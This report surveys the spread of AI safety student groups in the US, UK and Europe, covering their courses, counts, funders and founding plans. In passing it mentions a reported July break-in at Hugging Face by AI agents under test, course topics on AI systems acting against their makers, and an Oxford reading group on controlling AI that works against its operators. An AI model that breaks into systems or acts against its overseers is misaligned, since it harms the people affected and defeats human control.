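# The Spread of AI Safety Student Groups at Universities in the US, UK and Europe

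## What an AI safety student group is and where the first ones came from

An AI safety student group is a student-run university group whose stated purpose is to reduce serious risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Its members study how AI systems might cause great harm, discuss research on preventing it, and help one another work towards jobs in the field. Most of these groups date from 2022 or later. Groups with "safety" or "alignment" in their names now exist at Harvard, MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, Georgia Tech, Oxford, Cambridge, ETH Zurich and many other universities.

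The groups differ in how they describe the danger. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) calls itself a club "for people worried about human extinction due to AI". Georgia Tech's news office, in an April 2026 profile of the university's AI Safety Initiative, described the concerns more broadly, including the use of AI in war and how society should govern AI. Students at Northwestern, advertising their *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship* (2025), summed up the field with the question "How do we make AI robustly serve human values?"

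"Student group" is also a slightly imprecise label. MIT officially recognizes MAIA, but the group also admits independent researchers and students of other universities, as long as they live near Boston. Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024) reported that the Harvard group, two years after its founding, had an office and a philanthropic donor but was still hoping for official recognition.

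Technical AI safety, one of the subject's two halves, is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended. Developers train modern AI systems on data instead of writing their rules by hand, so even they often cannot tell why a system gave a particular answer. One student project at Harvard, which The Harvard Crimson described in March 2023, tried to find the components of AI systems responsible for a specific behavior. Finding the part that produces a bad behavior might make it possible to check for that behavior or change it.

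AI governance, which many groups call AI policy, is work on the laws, policies and institutions that control how companies and governments build and use AI. Georgia Tech's students have done some of this work by answering Requests for Information, notices in which US federal agencies ask the public for facts and opinions on a policy question.

A student group with "alignment" in its name may well teach policy too, although people often use the word for technical work alone. In *The Tree of Life*, his 2022 plan for the Stanford group, Mukobi used it for governance as well, partly to distinguish the new group from an existing research center with "AI safety" in its name.

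### What happens in a term

Most students join through an introductory fellowship, which is a reading course held in small discussion groups over several weeks, rather than a stipend or a research post. At MIT, the fall 2026 course lasts eight weeks. MAIA's *Get Involved* describes sections of about ten people who meet weekly with two facilitators in the group's office, over a dinner the group provides. There is no homework. The topics include where AI development is heading, evidence that some systems already act against their makers' intentions, how this could cause harm, technical remedies, policy, and careers.

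Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST, formerly the Harvard AI Safety Team or HAIST) runs separate courses on the technical and policy sides of AI safety, and students may take both. The *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* does not cover governance. Its participants often read research papers and should already know the basic ideas of machine learning. The *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* covers questions such as whether liability law could push companies towards more careful development and how well US export controls have worked.

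These courses are short. Harvard's technical fellowship meets for two hours a week over eight weeks, or sixteen hours in all. Northwestern's, in spring 2025, asked for an hour of reading and an hour of discussion a week over six weeks, or twelve hours. That is enough time to learn what the arguments are and meet other people who care about them, but not to become a researcher. Much of what the groups do afterwards is meant to provide the training that the courses leave out.

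Students who want to continue can become members. At MIT, the application takes about an hour, and the executive board decides case by case. Applicants who have already done safety research can skip the introductory course. Members get an office open day and night, computing resources for research, and a weekly discussion of recent papers.

Oxford's group, OAISI, has a similar schedule. In late 2025 it held Monday dinners where researchers told one another about new technical work. It also had a reading group on "control", the study of how to stop an AI system from doing damage even if the system is working against its operators. On Thursdays from five to nine, students worked on projects in the computer science department. There was pizza, and a list of project ideas for students who didn't have their own.

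The groups also hold talks and social events, which often overlap because students usually get more out of a meal with a visiting researcher than a lecture. MAIA's recent guests for small-group conversations came from OpenAI, Redwood Research (a nonprofit that does technical safety research) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations in the field. Once a semester, the MIT and Harvard groups hold a joint weekend retreat with professors and people who work on AI safety. Outside term, students can attend a machine-learning engineering bootcamp, which aims to teach them enough to reproduce a published paper's results.

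Some students also do supervised research, joining a project under someone more experienced. Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, has recruited many undergraduates from the AI Safety Initiative for his projects and told the university's news office that he thinks of the group as "like a third lab". The same profile describes Ishan Khire, a first-year student who went to one general meeting, took the six-week fellowship, and through people he met there began research with a member of the computing faculty. His project was to predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins. The group did help him into research, but protein structure is not obviously AI safety, so a group's count of the students it has helped into research may include some working on other subjects.

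Few groups offer all of this. At the University of Bristol, BAISC's *University of Bristol's Student-Run AI Safety Group* lists three reading groups (core, technical and policy) and a calendar. The sessions draw on courses other organizations wrote. A handful of students can keep this going between exams much more easily than they could run an office in Harvard Square.

### AI safety on campus before 2022

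Before 2022, students who wanted to discuss AI safety on campus usually did so in an effective altruism group. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Its university groups discuss causes such as global poverty and animal welfare, and by 2022 many people in the movement considered advanced AI one of the most important causes.

Stanford Effective Altruism, for instance, organized a seminar series with nine invited researchers, including some from OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The talks were short and left plenty of time for argument. The organizers wanted to advance research, and a beginner would probably have struggled with topics such as "embedded agency", the subject of one evening, which is the problem of how an agent can reason about a world it is part of.

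AI safety was also discussed outside EA groups. At Cambridge, a seminar without the EA name met weekly to hear a short presentation of a technical paper and discuss it. According to University of Cambridge's *Engineering Safe AI seminar group*, visitors got free pizza and needed only a basic grasp of machine learning. The talks archive, University of Cambridge's *Engineering Safe AI*, has 38 entries, the latest from June 2019.

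When organizers in Cambridge held open discussions of papers, newcomers could not follow and did not come back, while experienced members kept having to explain the same basic ideas. The organizers therefore adopted a fixed syllabus. Richard Ngo, later a researcher at OpenAI, chose and ordered the readings, and from 2021 the Cambridge EA group ran them as a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Participants read for a couple of hours a week and then met in a small group with a facilitator. The format came from the EA groups' introductory course, which was already called a "fellowship".

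The course soon spread beyond Cambridge. Its organizers founded BlueDot Impact in 2022 to run it, and BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 400 participants in the first AI safety course that year and more than 10,000 people trained across all its subjects by 2026. For student organizers elsewhere, the syllabus mattered more than the online course, because it let anyone with a room, some food and a few people who had done the reading run an introduction to AI safety without designing one. Stanford's EA group ran the course locally in the spring of 2022.

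### Why organizers wanted separate groups

Mukobi gives the fullest explanation of why students started new groups when EA groups already had the readings and speakers. Over the previous year, Stanford's EA group had scheduled more and more AI events. When it advertised an AI speaker at its Monday dinners by emailing students it did not know, many people came whom the organizers had never met. Some of them had heard of the EA group's introductory fellowship and had decided not to apply. Mukobi concluded that EA groups were a poor way to introduce students to AI safety, because a person can work on AI safety without an EA outlook and because some things about EA put capable students off.

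Some EA members also complained that the group sometimes felt as if it was only about AI, with no space for other causes. Moving the AI events into a separate group would make room for those causes and give the guests at the Monday dinners a group they might join. Stanford's organizers went on to make this split.

The emphasis was different at Harvard, where Alexander Davies founded the group. He told the Crimson that he had encountered the arguments about AI risk after he began doing machine learning research, and that he wanted to create the intellectual community he had lacked when he first got interested. He described AI safety first as "an interesting technical problem" and then as an important one. A computer science student could follow that pitch without engaging with moral philosophy.

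The claim that EA was putting students off rests on what a few organizers noticed at dinner, and Mukobi gives no counts. A student who comes for a free meal and a speaker but won't sign up for weeks of reading may be avoiding the reading rather than EA. I would not put much weight on the claim without a survey of the people who stayed away. The complaint about crowding out is somewhat firmer because members made it directly to the organizers, though "some" members could mean only a few.

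The new groups kept their ties to EA. Mukobi had belonged to Stanford's EA club, according to *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a Washington Post report reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News. He planned to send EA members interested in AI to the new group. He still wanted students who were fairly altruistic and concerned about safety, because a group that teaches people about powerful AI can end up training people who make it more powerful.

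The first groups were founded at about the same time. Harvard's began in the spring of 2022, according to both the Crimson and Harvard Magazine. Stanford's organizers decided that spring to form a separate group, and Mukobi announced it in the summer. He credited Davies at Harvard and Michael Chen, of the EA group at Georgia Tech, with many of the ideas. MAIA says it started in 2022 but doesn't give a month. Gaurav Sett founded the AI Safety Initiative at Georgia Tech the same year.

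### Who wrote the evidence

Information about these groups comes from several kinds of document, each of which is incomplete. Directories name groups but may list defunct ones for years. Grant records show what a funder paid and for what purpose, but little about what the students then did. Rosters are useful because comparing lists of officers from different years can show whether a group passed to new people. Surveys reach only people who are still around to answer.

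Founding plans need particular care because they describe what organizers hoped to do. In June 2023 Mukobi added a note to his plan saying that the group had had a good first year but had "diverged significantly" from parts of it. Even a group's current website can be misleading. AISST's page for its technical fellowship invited applications for spring 2026 while still listing fall 2023 as the most recent time the course had run. Organizers are often frank about mistakes in their retrospectives, but they are assessing their own work.

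A problem with nearly all of this material is that organizers or funders wrote it, often to win recruits or money. *Help us launch AI safety university groups*, a 2026 appeal by people who help students start new groups, asks readers to refer possible founders and tells them to "have a low bar". Such an appeal is legitimate, but it is unlikely to dwell on reasons not to start a group. University news offices like good news about their students. Outside journalism is scarce, and much of what the Crimson printed about the Harvard group in 2023 came from the group's own leaders and members. The Washington Post report is one of the few pieces by writers with no stake in the groups' success.

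Groups that failed seldom left a written account. When a club folds after two terms, its organizers have usually graduated or moved on, and no funder expects a report on how it ended. A survival rate calculated from the published accounts will therefore be too high.

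## How many groups there are: directories and program rosters

Nobody keeps a complete register of AI safety student groups. Published figures suggest that 70 to 100 exist worldwide in 2026, about half of them in the United States.

In 2024, organizers of 13 groups pooled their advice and wrote that the number of university groups had grown "from nearly zero to ~70" within a few years, though they did not list the groups. Many later figures come from Kairos, a nonprofit that mentors and funds organizers through its Pathfinder Fellowship. Kairos publishes these figures on its home page and in job advertisements such as *Head of Groups*, from September 2026.

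*Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) counts how many leading American universities have a group. Chin and Rodskog run the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students to start groups at universities without one. The public directory *In-person AI safety communities* lists groups and rates how active each one is. Members of Alignment Ecosystem Development, a project that builds websites and other tools for the field, maintain it.

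| Date | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 70 | University groups that organizers believed to exist, worldwide | Organizers of 13 groups |
| By 2025 | over 35 | Universities whose organizers had received help from Kairos's earlier mentoring program | Kairos |
| Spring 2025 | about 50 | Groups in the worldwide network that this program supported | Kairos |
| Fall 2025 | 65 fellows, 51 universities, 11 countries | Organizers in one Pathfinder round | Kairos |
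| Autumn 2025 | "nearly 100" | Groups in the "global network" | Kairos |
| Late 2025 | over 40 | Groups that Kairos had helped to start, in total | Kairos |
| 30 March 2026 | 57 | Listed groups in the US, the UK and continental Europe, leaving out inactive ones | Count from *In-person AI safety communities* |
| July 2026 | 37 of 100 | Top US universities with a group | Chin and Rodskog |
| By early September 2026 | over 100 | Organizers in Pathfinder per semester | Kairos |
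| September 2026 | "nearly 100" | Groups in the "global network" | Kairos |

### Why the figures do not form a series

Three of these rows give counts of about 70 in 2024, 51 in fall 2025 and 37 in summer 2026. Each number counts something different, so together they don't show that half the groups closed in two years.

The figure of 70 was an estimate of all the groups in the world. The figure of 51 is the number of universities where at least one organizer won a place in one semester's round of the Pathfinder Fellowship, a selective program run by Kairos. It would miss a healthy group whose organizers had not applied or had been turned down. The fellowship also lets experienced organizers apply for money without the mentoring, so some well-established groups may have no fellows. The figure of 37 leaves out groups outside the United States and American groups outside the top 100.

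Growth in the number of organizers may overstate growth in the number of groups. According to Kairos, Pathfinder went from 15 organizers per semester to over 100, but organizers apply individually and a group can have several. The 2026 figure presumably includes the round for which Pathfinder Fellowship's *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* took applications until 28 July. Kairos did not say how many universities the organizers came from. At the fall 2025 ratio of 65 fellows to 51 universities, 100 organizers would represent about 78 universities. This is a rough estimate, because the ratio depends on how many organizers each group sends.

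Kairos, which started in mid-2024, says the global network grew "from a few dozen to nearly 100", but the organizers of the 13 groups estimated that about 70 groups already existed that year. If both 70 and 100 are roughly right, the number has risen by about two-fifths since then, much less than Kairos's claim implies. Kairos may have counted only the groups it supported at the start and all the groups it knew of at the end.

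The end of that range is also doubtful. Kairos used "nearly 100" in autumn 2025 and kept it in the September 2026 advertisement, although it had updated other numbers there. It seems more likely that nobody had recounted than that new groups had exactly replaced those that closed.

Claims about who started the groups may overlap too, because several people can help start the same group. Kairos says it has incubated more than 40 groups. Chin and Rodskog credit Tzu Kit Chan, an adviser to their initiative, with seeding or mentoring more than 50. If no group were counted twice, the total would be over 90, or nearly every group in the world.

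### The US, the UK and continental Europe

None of the totals above has a published breakdown by region, but the directory makes a rough one possible. The count below uses the version of 30 March 2026. It includes each group or community that is based at a single university, focuses mainly on AI safety, and was not marked inactive by the maintainers. Scandinavia counts as part of continental Europe.

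| Region | Groups | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 38 | 37 universities and colleges (Yale has separate technical and policy groups) |
| United Kingdom | 4 | Cambridge, Durham, Edinburgh, Oxford |
| Continental Europe | 15 | Netherlands 6, Germany 3, Switzerland 2, and one each in Italy, Norway, Spain and Sweden |

Two entries were borderline. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub is counted, although it also includes professionals from the city. The Eindhoven AI Safety Team is not counted because its entry mentions neither students nor a university. Reversing both decisions would leave three groups in the UK and 16 in continental Europe.

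The American lead is large, but the rule exaggerates it by leaving out city and national groups, which students in Europe often have instead of a group at their own university. For instance, it excludes AI Safety Hungary, which runs courses and mentoring for students and professionals across the country, and local groups in Paris, Berlin and Stockholm, which students may well attend. Even so, the Netherlands has more listed groups than the whole of the UK, with one each in Groningen, Delft, Tilburg, Amsterdam, Utrecht and Nijmegen.

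Applying the same rule to the rest of the world adds at least 15 groups, at universities from Toronto to Lagos, for a total of at least 72. Bryce Robertson gave a much higher figure of "over 100" when he announced a map of the directory, but he was counting in-person communities of every kind, including city meetups and shared offices.

### Stale entries and missing groups

The maintainers of a directory like this may not hear that a group has closed, so it can stay listed as "active" and inflate the count. They did mark the group at Uppsala inactive, explaining that its original organizer no longer had time for it. In March 2026, they had marked none of the 38 American student groups inactive. It is unlikely that no American group had closed, so either the maintainers delete American groups that close or some of the 38 have stopped meeting.

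The list of universities where Chin and Rodskog want to start groups provides a partial check on the directory. It includes the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California (USC), which both have a "semi-active" group in the directory. A Pennsylvania student has since asked online for help restarting AI safety activity there, which suggests that the directory was out of date. Ohio State is also on the list. An undated copy of *In-person AI safety communities* shows an active group there, but the March version has no entry for it.

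Other differences between the two copies show how much a small regional count can depend on when it is made. The undated copy lists a student group at the Sorbonne, while the March copy lists none at any French university. A group at Erasmus University Rotterdam is marked active in one copy and inactive in the other.

Missing groups, by contrast, make the count too low. The March directory does not list the Bristol group, the group Rodskog founded at the University of California, Santa Barbara, or VAISI, which Chin founded. Eight of the 57 groups in the count have no website, so an outsider would struggle to find them without the directory. There are probably others like them that nobody has submitted.

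The directory appears to be missing at least five of the American groups that Chin and Rodskog counted. They found groups at 37 of the top 100 universities, and the directory also lists groups at 37 American universities and colleges. Five of the directory's 37 are unlikely to be among theirs. Chin and Rodskog found no group at Pennsylvania or USC, and Berea College, Minerva University and Sonoma State are very unlikely to be in any top 100. That leaves at most 32 universities that could be in both sets, so the directory omits at least five that Chin and Rodskog counted. Some of those five groups may have started between March and July.

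Allowing for both overcounting and undercounting, a reasonable guess is 60 to 70 groups across the three regions. In this total, a club with an office and paid staff and a group of four students with a reading list each count as one group.

### Leading American universities without a group

Chin and Rodskog report that 37 of the top 100 American universities have a group, based on a dataset they say was compiled by hand. Their post does not name the ranking that defines the top 100. The choice of ranking matters less for the overall picture than for universities near the bottom of the list, which may be in one ranking's top 100 but not another's.

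They name 36 priority schools:

- Large public universities: North Carolina at Chapel Hill, Texas A&M, Ohio State, UC Davis, Georgia, Virginia Tech, North Carolina State, Penn State and Michigan State.
- Other universities: Duke, Pennsylvania, Vanderbilt, New York University (NYU), Johns Hopkins, Notre Dame, Emory, USC, William & Mary, Tulane, Wake Forest, Boston College, Northeastern, Miami, Brigham Young and Howard.
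- Small colleges: Spelman, Harvey Mudd, Pomona, Claremont McKenna, Swarthmore, Williams, Barnard, Carleton, Wellesley, Bowdoin and Grinnell.

These are the places where the AI Safety Seeding Initiative most wants to find founders, so the list is not a full inventory of the 63. Rankings also usually list the 11 small colleges separately from the large research universities, in which case the colleges would not be among the 63. The initiative began with American universities because its members knew them best and had limited time. Chin, a co-leader of the initiative, said in a comment that they were moving towards working in other countries too. There is no equivalent list for Britain or continental Europe.

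Chin and Rodskog also write that "some 200k students" attend top-30 universities that have no AI safety group. Very large universities such as NYU and USC can account for much of that total. If the "semi-active" group at USC turned out to be active, the total would fall by tens of thousands, even if only a dozen people went to its meetings.

The figure is a fair measure of how many students have no local group, but a poor guide to how many would join one, since a new club with two or three organizers can teach perhaps a few dozen people in a term. For someone deciding where to start a group, the list of universities without one is more useful. One would expect Duke and Johns Hopkins to have enough students interested in AI, and Chin and Rodskog may well be right that what is missing there is someone willing to start a group.

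### Sign-ups in autumn 2026

Most groups recruit at the start of the academic year, and autumn 2026 followed a summer of alarming AI news. Comparing applications to the same introductory course in autumn 2025 and autumn 2026 would show whether the news attracted more students. The groups do not appear to have published these application numbers.

The closest evidence comes from SPAR, a part-time remote program in which beginners do research under experienced mentors. Kairos, which runs it, received 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. A larger share of the new applications seemed weak, but the number of strong ones also rose. Many applicants to Kairos and similar organizations said they became interested because of recent developments, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI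 was testing.

These applications probably reflect wider interest in AI safety, but they don't measure sign-ups at student groups. SPAR takes people from all over the world, including some who are not students, and a person can apply without committing to weekly meetings on a campus. Kairos expected to accept only "well over 500" people for the round. Capacity could limit student groups too, since a course with two facilitators has the same number of seats even if twice as many people apply.

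## Who pays for the groups and trains their organizers: grant and program records

Most of the documented money for AI safety student groups comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025. It paid student organizers directly from 2022 until July 2025. It now pays Kairos, which funds the groups and trains their organizers through the Pathfinder Fellowship. Money from a university department or student union would not appear in either organization's records, so the foundation's share of total funding is unknown.

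### The University Organizer Fellowship

In August 2022 Bergal and Zabel, who worked on student programs at Open Philanthropy, introduced the University Group Organizer Fellowship. It paid student group organizers for their time and covered their groups' expenses. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports EA groups, had run an earlier program, but Open Philanthropy wanted to fund a wider range of groups, including ones focused directly on AI safety. Bergal said she was excited about the new Harvard group.

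Like Mukobi, Zabel argued that people could care about AI risk without first accepting any EA philosophy. She also had some evidence that student groups influence careers, from a survey in which Open Philanthropy asked people working on projects it valued highly what had put them on that path. Respondents gave EA groups 6–7% of the credit they assigned to all EA-related sources, most of it to student groups. This evidence was about EA groups, so Open Philanthropy was guessing that groups with a narrower subject would do as well.

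Bergal looked for organizers who were open-minded, understood their group's subject, cared about the group and would not put people off socially. She was wary of ambitious organizers with a weak grasp of the arguments, because they could misrepresent those arguments to many students. By the time of the announcement, the foundation had evaluated 78 organizers directly and offered funding to 47 (60%).

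The pay was good for student work. Under terms that Open Philanthropy later published, undergraduates in the US typically received the equivalent of $21–27 an hour and other part-time organizers $25–32. Most recipients worked 15 hours a week or less. Full-time organizers in the US could get $5,500–7,000 a month, plus $10,000 a year for health insurance. Zabel had worried that generous pay would attract people who did not share the foundation's goals and might look frivolous, but she thought the risk worth taking for a few years. She wrote that raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth it if it made a very strong group even five percentage points more likely.

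Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* lists a total of $6,798,374 for 2022 to 2024. The April 2024 version of the record already included about $5.87 million of that. The total combines EA groups and AI safety groups without a breakdown, so it is only an upper limit on what AI safety groups received through the fellowship.

The record also lists more than 100 places where the foundation supported organizers, but most entries give only the university's name. The list includes Duke, Vanderbilt and William & Mary, three of the universities where Chin and Rodskog wanted to start an AI safety group in 2026. The foundation may have paid for EA groups there, or for AI safety groups that later closed, but the list does not show which.

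### Mentoring and organizer workshops

The fellowship did not include mentoring, so Open Philanthropy referred organizers to other programs for it. CEA began adapting its program for EA groups to serve AI safety groups as well. Covarrubias (2023) reported in *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* that CEA had spent two semesters testing a scheme within that program that matched AI safety organizers with experienced mentors. Covarrubias wanted to make the scheme a separate program, called the Fieldbuilder Support Program.

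His main reasons were that AI safety groups needed things EA groups did not, such as technical training, and that a program known for its work with EA groups might not reach organizers from outside the movement. He also planned a library of written advice for new organizers, and wanted to spend the first month with the groups at Harvard, Stanford and MIT to find out what they had learned. If he followed that plan, much of the advice later groups received came from three wealthy universities with unusually strong computer science departments.

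Organizers also met in person at OASIS, a small retreat where Constellation, an AI safety research center in Berkeley, helped the organizers of leading groups plan their semester. Covarrubias wrote that it took place in "early February of this year", but his document is dated December 2023 and he later revised it, so the year could be 2023 or 2024. Open Philanthropy paid for at least two other multi-day workshops for organizers through the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), the nonprofit parent of the Harvard and MIT groups. Open Philanthropy's grant records do not name these workshops, so it is unclear whether they were further rounds of OASIS.

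The Fieldbuilder Support Program left CEA in 2024. That October, Covarrubias and Topaz (2024) announced in *Introducing Kairos* that their new organization would run it alongside SPAR, the remote research program. Organizers got three weeks of mentoring to prepare for the semester, and most then kept their mentor until the semester ended.

According to Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project*, which reproduces the grant record, Open Philanthropy gave Kairos $886,285 the same month for advising, workshops, residencies and mentoring for AI safety groups. So the foundation was already paying for both the groups' expenses and much of their mentoring, but organizers had to apply to two places.

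### Why Open Philanthropy handed the groups to Kairos

Open Philanthropy gave up the fellowship in two stages. Rose (2024) announced in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* that from the start of 2025 EA groups would have to apply to CEA instead. The foundation would also stop paying student organizers for their time, but would still cover the expenses of AI safety groups. In January 2025 it made an exception for graduate students who ran groups outside EA, explaining that paying graduate students was less unusual than paying undergraduates and that graduate students gave up more, on average, by spending time on a group.

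In the second stage, on 22 July 2025, Open Philanthropy closed its program for university groups and passed most AI safety groups to Kairos. It said it generally preferred to move its small grants programs elsewhere but had previously seen no clear candidate to take over this one. It thought organizers benefited from more active support than it had given them, and that Kairos had the team and experience to provide it. It said its opinion of student groups had not changed.

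Kairos gave similar reasons, saying that a smaller organization could respond to each organizer's needs and that students could get money and mentoring from one program. It promised about the same level of funding as before and a similar standard for admission.

These reasons are plausible, because a grant of a few thousand dollars to a student takes time to assess and answer questions about, and a large foundation has bigger grants to make. Coefficient Giving's later spending also suggests that its opinion was unchanged, as it said. Kairos (2026) announced that the foundation had committed to give it $50 million over two years. Without that spending, the statement would be weaker evidence, since a funder that had lost interest might have said the same.

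That sum also has to pay for SPAR, career workshops, an incubator for new organizations and several other projects, and Kairos has not published the student groups' share. It plans to do more for the groups through a new Groups team, which will fund regional organizers who each look after several groups, arrange for organizers to spend time with other groups, and support more student-run events. Kairos says it became keener on supporting groups because it estimates that its most promising participants now start useful work within five to nine months, down from one to three years. Among student organizers, that estimate may apply to only about the top 30%.

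### How support reaches a group now

Each organizer applies separately to the fall 2026 Pathfinder Fellowship, and the application takes about an hour. Applicants answer some questions in writing and record themselves answering two more. Kairos makes most decisions without a call. Decisions were due six days after the deadline, and the kickoff event was on 7 August, before the start of the American academic year.

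Kairos then matches each fellow with a more experienced organizer. According to Pathfinder's *Apply as a Mentor*, mentors should typically have spent at least a year running a university group and be able to join three weekly, hour-long calls. The full program lasts a semester. Fellows can also attend workshops, talk to organizers elsewhere and use a library of several dozen articles on running a group, which is much like the library Covarrubias had planned.

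Under the terms Kairos announced in July 2025, a group first gets $500. The fellow then drafts a budget with the mentor's help, and Kairos uses it to decide on longer-term funding. The group can spend the money on food, room bookings, speakers or computing power for research projects.

Many student clubs are not legal entities, which makes it awkward to give them money. Kairos therefore uses fiscal sponsorship, in which an established nonprofit holds and manages money for such groups. The sponsor is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). Organizers pay with a card that has a spending limit.

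Open Philanthropy paid a group's money into an organizer's bank account. A student might have several thousand dollars for group dinners in the same account as their rent money, and have to work out whether any of it was taxable. The card avoids most of these problems and makes the groups' spending easier to track.

Undergraduates no longer get paid for organizing. Selected graduate students may receive a stipend. When Pathfinder began, Kairos was still working out whether BERI would hire these students as contractors or employees.

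Experienced organizers who do not need a mentor and groups in exceptional circumstances can apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant at any time of year. These grants can pay for a group's general budget or add money for a single event, such as a hackathon. On the spring 2026 application form, Kairos asks organizers to choose between funding alone and funding with mentorship.

### Looking for founders

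Pathfinder can help only students who know it exists and want to run a group. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, began looking for other students in July 2026. Its members search LinkedIn, Reddit, online forums and chat servers for students who seem interested in AI safety. They also ask people in the field for names.

A promising student gets a 20-minute call that requires no preparation. The initiative uses it to find out whether the student cares about the mission, knows something about AI safety, takes initiative and has enough time. It then helps the founder find other organizers, build a website, plan the first term and apply to Pathfinder. It may also give the most promising groups strategic advice, or have its own members or volunteers from other groups do some of the organizing.

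Chin and Rodskog think many of these universities already have capable founders who have been put off or have never considered the idea. They write that speaking in public as the campus expert on AI safety can be frightening, and that the early months take a lot of time, which the best candidates often lack. Their method deals directly with both problems. It may not produce lasting groups, because a student who had to be found and persuaded may be less committed than one who started a group without help. It is too early to tell, since the first groups were due to launch in fall 2026.

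### The grants to the parent of the Harvard and MIT groups

CBAI's grants were on a different scale. Open Philanthropy's records often include the month of the previous grant, so most of the dates below can be worked out from them.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Probably February 2023 | $387,741 | Outreach and education on AI safety, including support for the Harvard and MIT groups |
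| Probably March 2023 | $151,678 | Leasing office space for the Harvard group |
| Probably August 2023 | $550,000 | Education and outreach for Harvard students |
| Probably December 2023 | $66,950 | A multi-day workshop for organizers of university AI groups |
| After December 2023 | $1,170,000 | Operating costs of the Harvard and MIT groups |
| After December 2023 | $78,000 | Another multi-day workshop for organizers |

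The six grants total about $2.40 million, or $2.34 million without the smaller of the two workshop grants. The list may be incomplete, and it leaves out anything that individual organizers received through the fellowship, whose record includes Harvard and MIT.

No ordinary group's accounts are available for comparison, but Open Philanthropy said in its terms for 2025 that groups commonly asked for $2,000 to $10,000 a year for expenses, though some larger groups needed more. Its $1.17 million grant for running the Harvard and MIT groups would have paid a year's expenses for 117 groups at $10,000 each, which is more groups than Kairos counts worldwide.

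This comparison makes the gap look somewhat larger than it was. The grant may have covered more than one year, and operating costs can include rent and salaries, whereas a small club usually meets in a free classroom and has no staff. Still, the Harvard and MIT groups clearly had far more money than most. Other organizers should be careful about treating them as models, because a student with $5,000 can use their reading list but can't afford an office like theirs.

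### The worry about depending on one funder

In 2022 Bergal and Zabel of Open Philanthropy wrote that having several strong organizations support student groups would bring a wider range of views and some healthy competition. They said they did not intend to "cover" the field themselves.

But other funders were already withdrawing. CEA stopped its program for a set of priority universities, partly because it thought Open Philanthropy was better placed to fund groups there. In *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding*, the EA Infrastructure Fund directed organizers to CEA and to Open Philanthropy's new fellowship. Both decisions were about EA groups, but most AI safety activity on campus had started in those groups.

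A dominant funder could shape what the groups teach. The AI Safety Initiative Groningen, a student group in the Netherlands, discussed this concern on its website after accepting a grant from Open Philanthropy. Its members noted that the foundation prioritized catastrophic risks from advanced AI over harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, and that some people accused it of using its wealth to push research and policy toward the same priorities.

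They also listed the foundation's ties to AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who provides much of its money, had invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's chief executive for most of its history, was married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders.

The Groningen organizers took the money anyway. They said the grant did not limit their independence because the only requirement was a written report of at least two paragraphs on how they had used it. This is good evidence that the foundation did not dictate a syllabus, at least in Groningen.

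Open Philanthropy could still have influenced the groups indirectly, through its choice of which ones to fund. According to the same statement, catastrophic risk was a key priority for the group, and Open Philanthropy was inclined to support the group for that reason. A funder that chooses groups which already share its priorities has little need to attach conditions. Students who wanted to run a club about AI and discrimination might never have applied, or might have been turned down, and neither outcome would appear in a grant record.

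Pathfinder also involves much more contact than a grant with a two-paragraph report. The Seeding Initiative screens possible founders for "mission alignment", and Kairos selects the fellows and the mentors who help with plans and budgets. Any of these people could affect what a group does, even if they only meant to help. There is a record of influence on Kairos itself, which thanked Coefficient Giving for "substantially shaping the strategy underlying our new plans". That strategy determines which programs Kairos runs but doesn't set the groups' weekly readings.

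In the comments on Kairos's $50 million announcement, one reader asked how Kairos would prevent the people it trained from helping AI companies move faster. A student group organizer who did not work at Kairos replied that Kairos screens applicants carefully for people who want AI to go well, and that the groups it supports cover many areas, including policy and technical research. The critic was not satisfied and wanted a serious effort to encourage people to leave jobs where they were making things worse.

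The organizer fairly answers the charge that Kairos only wants technical researchers by pointing to the range of subjects. The point about screening is less reassuring to anyone worried about uniformity, because a test of commitment to the mission will tend to exclude students who doubt parts of it.

The similarity of the groups' courses is weak evidence that funders shape what they teach. Most of the courses follow the Cambridge syllabus, which is a year older than Open Philanthropy's fellowship, and a new organizer has good reason to copy a course that already works. A comparison of what groups taught before and after they got funding would be better evidence, as would the applications and budgets that the funders turned down. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Kairos appears to have published those rejected applications and budgets.

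The effect of relying on one funder is much clearer in the organizers' pay. At the end of 2024, Open Philanthropy stopped stipends for undergraduates in every group in its program, and Kairos kept the rule. Students who need a part-time job to get through university may not be able to spend ten hours a week running a club unpaid, so the decision may have changed who leads the groups, even if it didn't change their reading lists.

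## The shared playbook: founding plans of 2022 and an organizers' poll of 2024

AI safety student groups tend to advertise widely at the start of term, teach a short reading course, and then concentrate on the students who want to continue. Students worked out most of this approach in 2022, while they were starting the first groups. The most detailed account is the plan for Stanford that Mukobi published on 2 July that year. In 2024 organizers from 13 groups compared their experiences, and about 15 organizers voted on a list of claims about how to run a group. Their votes show which of the early ideas organizers still believed in after two years of trying them.

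### The case for recruiting on campus

Mukobi listed seven assumptions behind his plan. Four of them make up the argument for starting a group:

1. AI safety is short of talented people, and more of them would improve the world.
2. Universities have many students who would be good at the work, which includes governance, security and operations as well as research.
3. Many of these students are not doing the work simply because they have never come across the subject.
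4. EA groups are not the best way to introduce them to it.

He also assumed that many interested students lacked skills, confidence or a mentor, and that one-to-one meetings and goals announced to the group would get them working.

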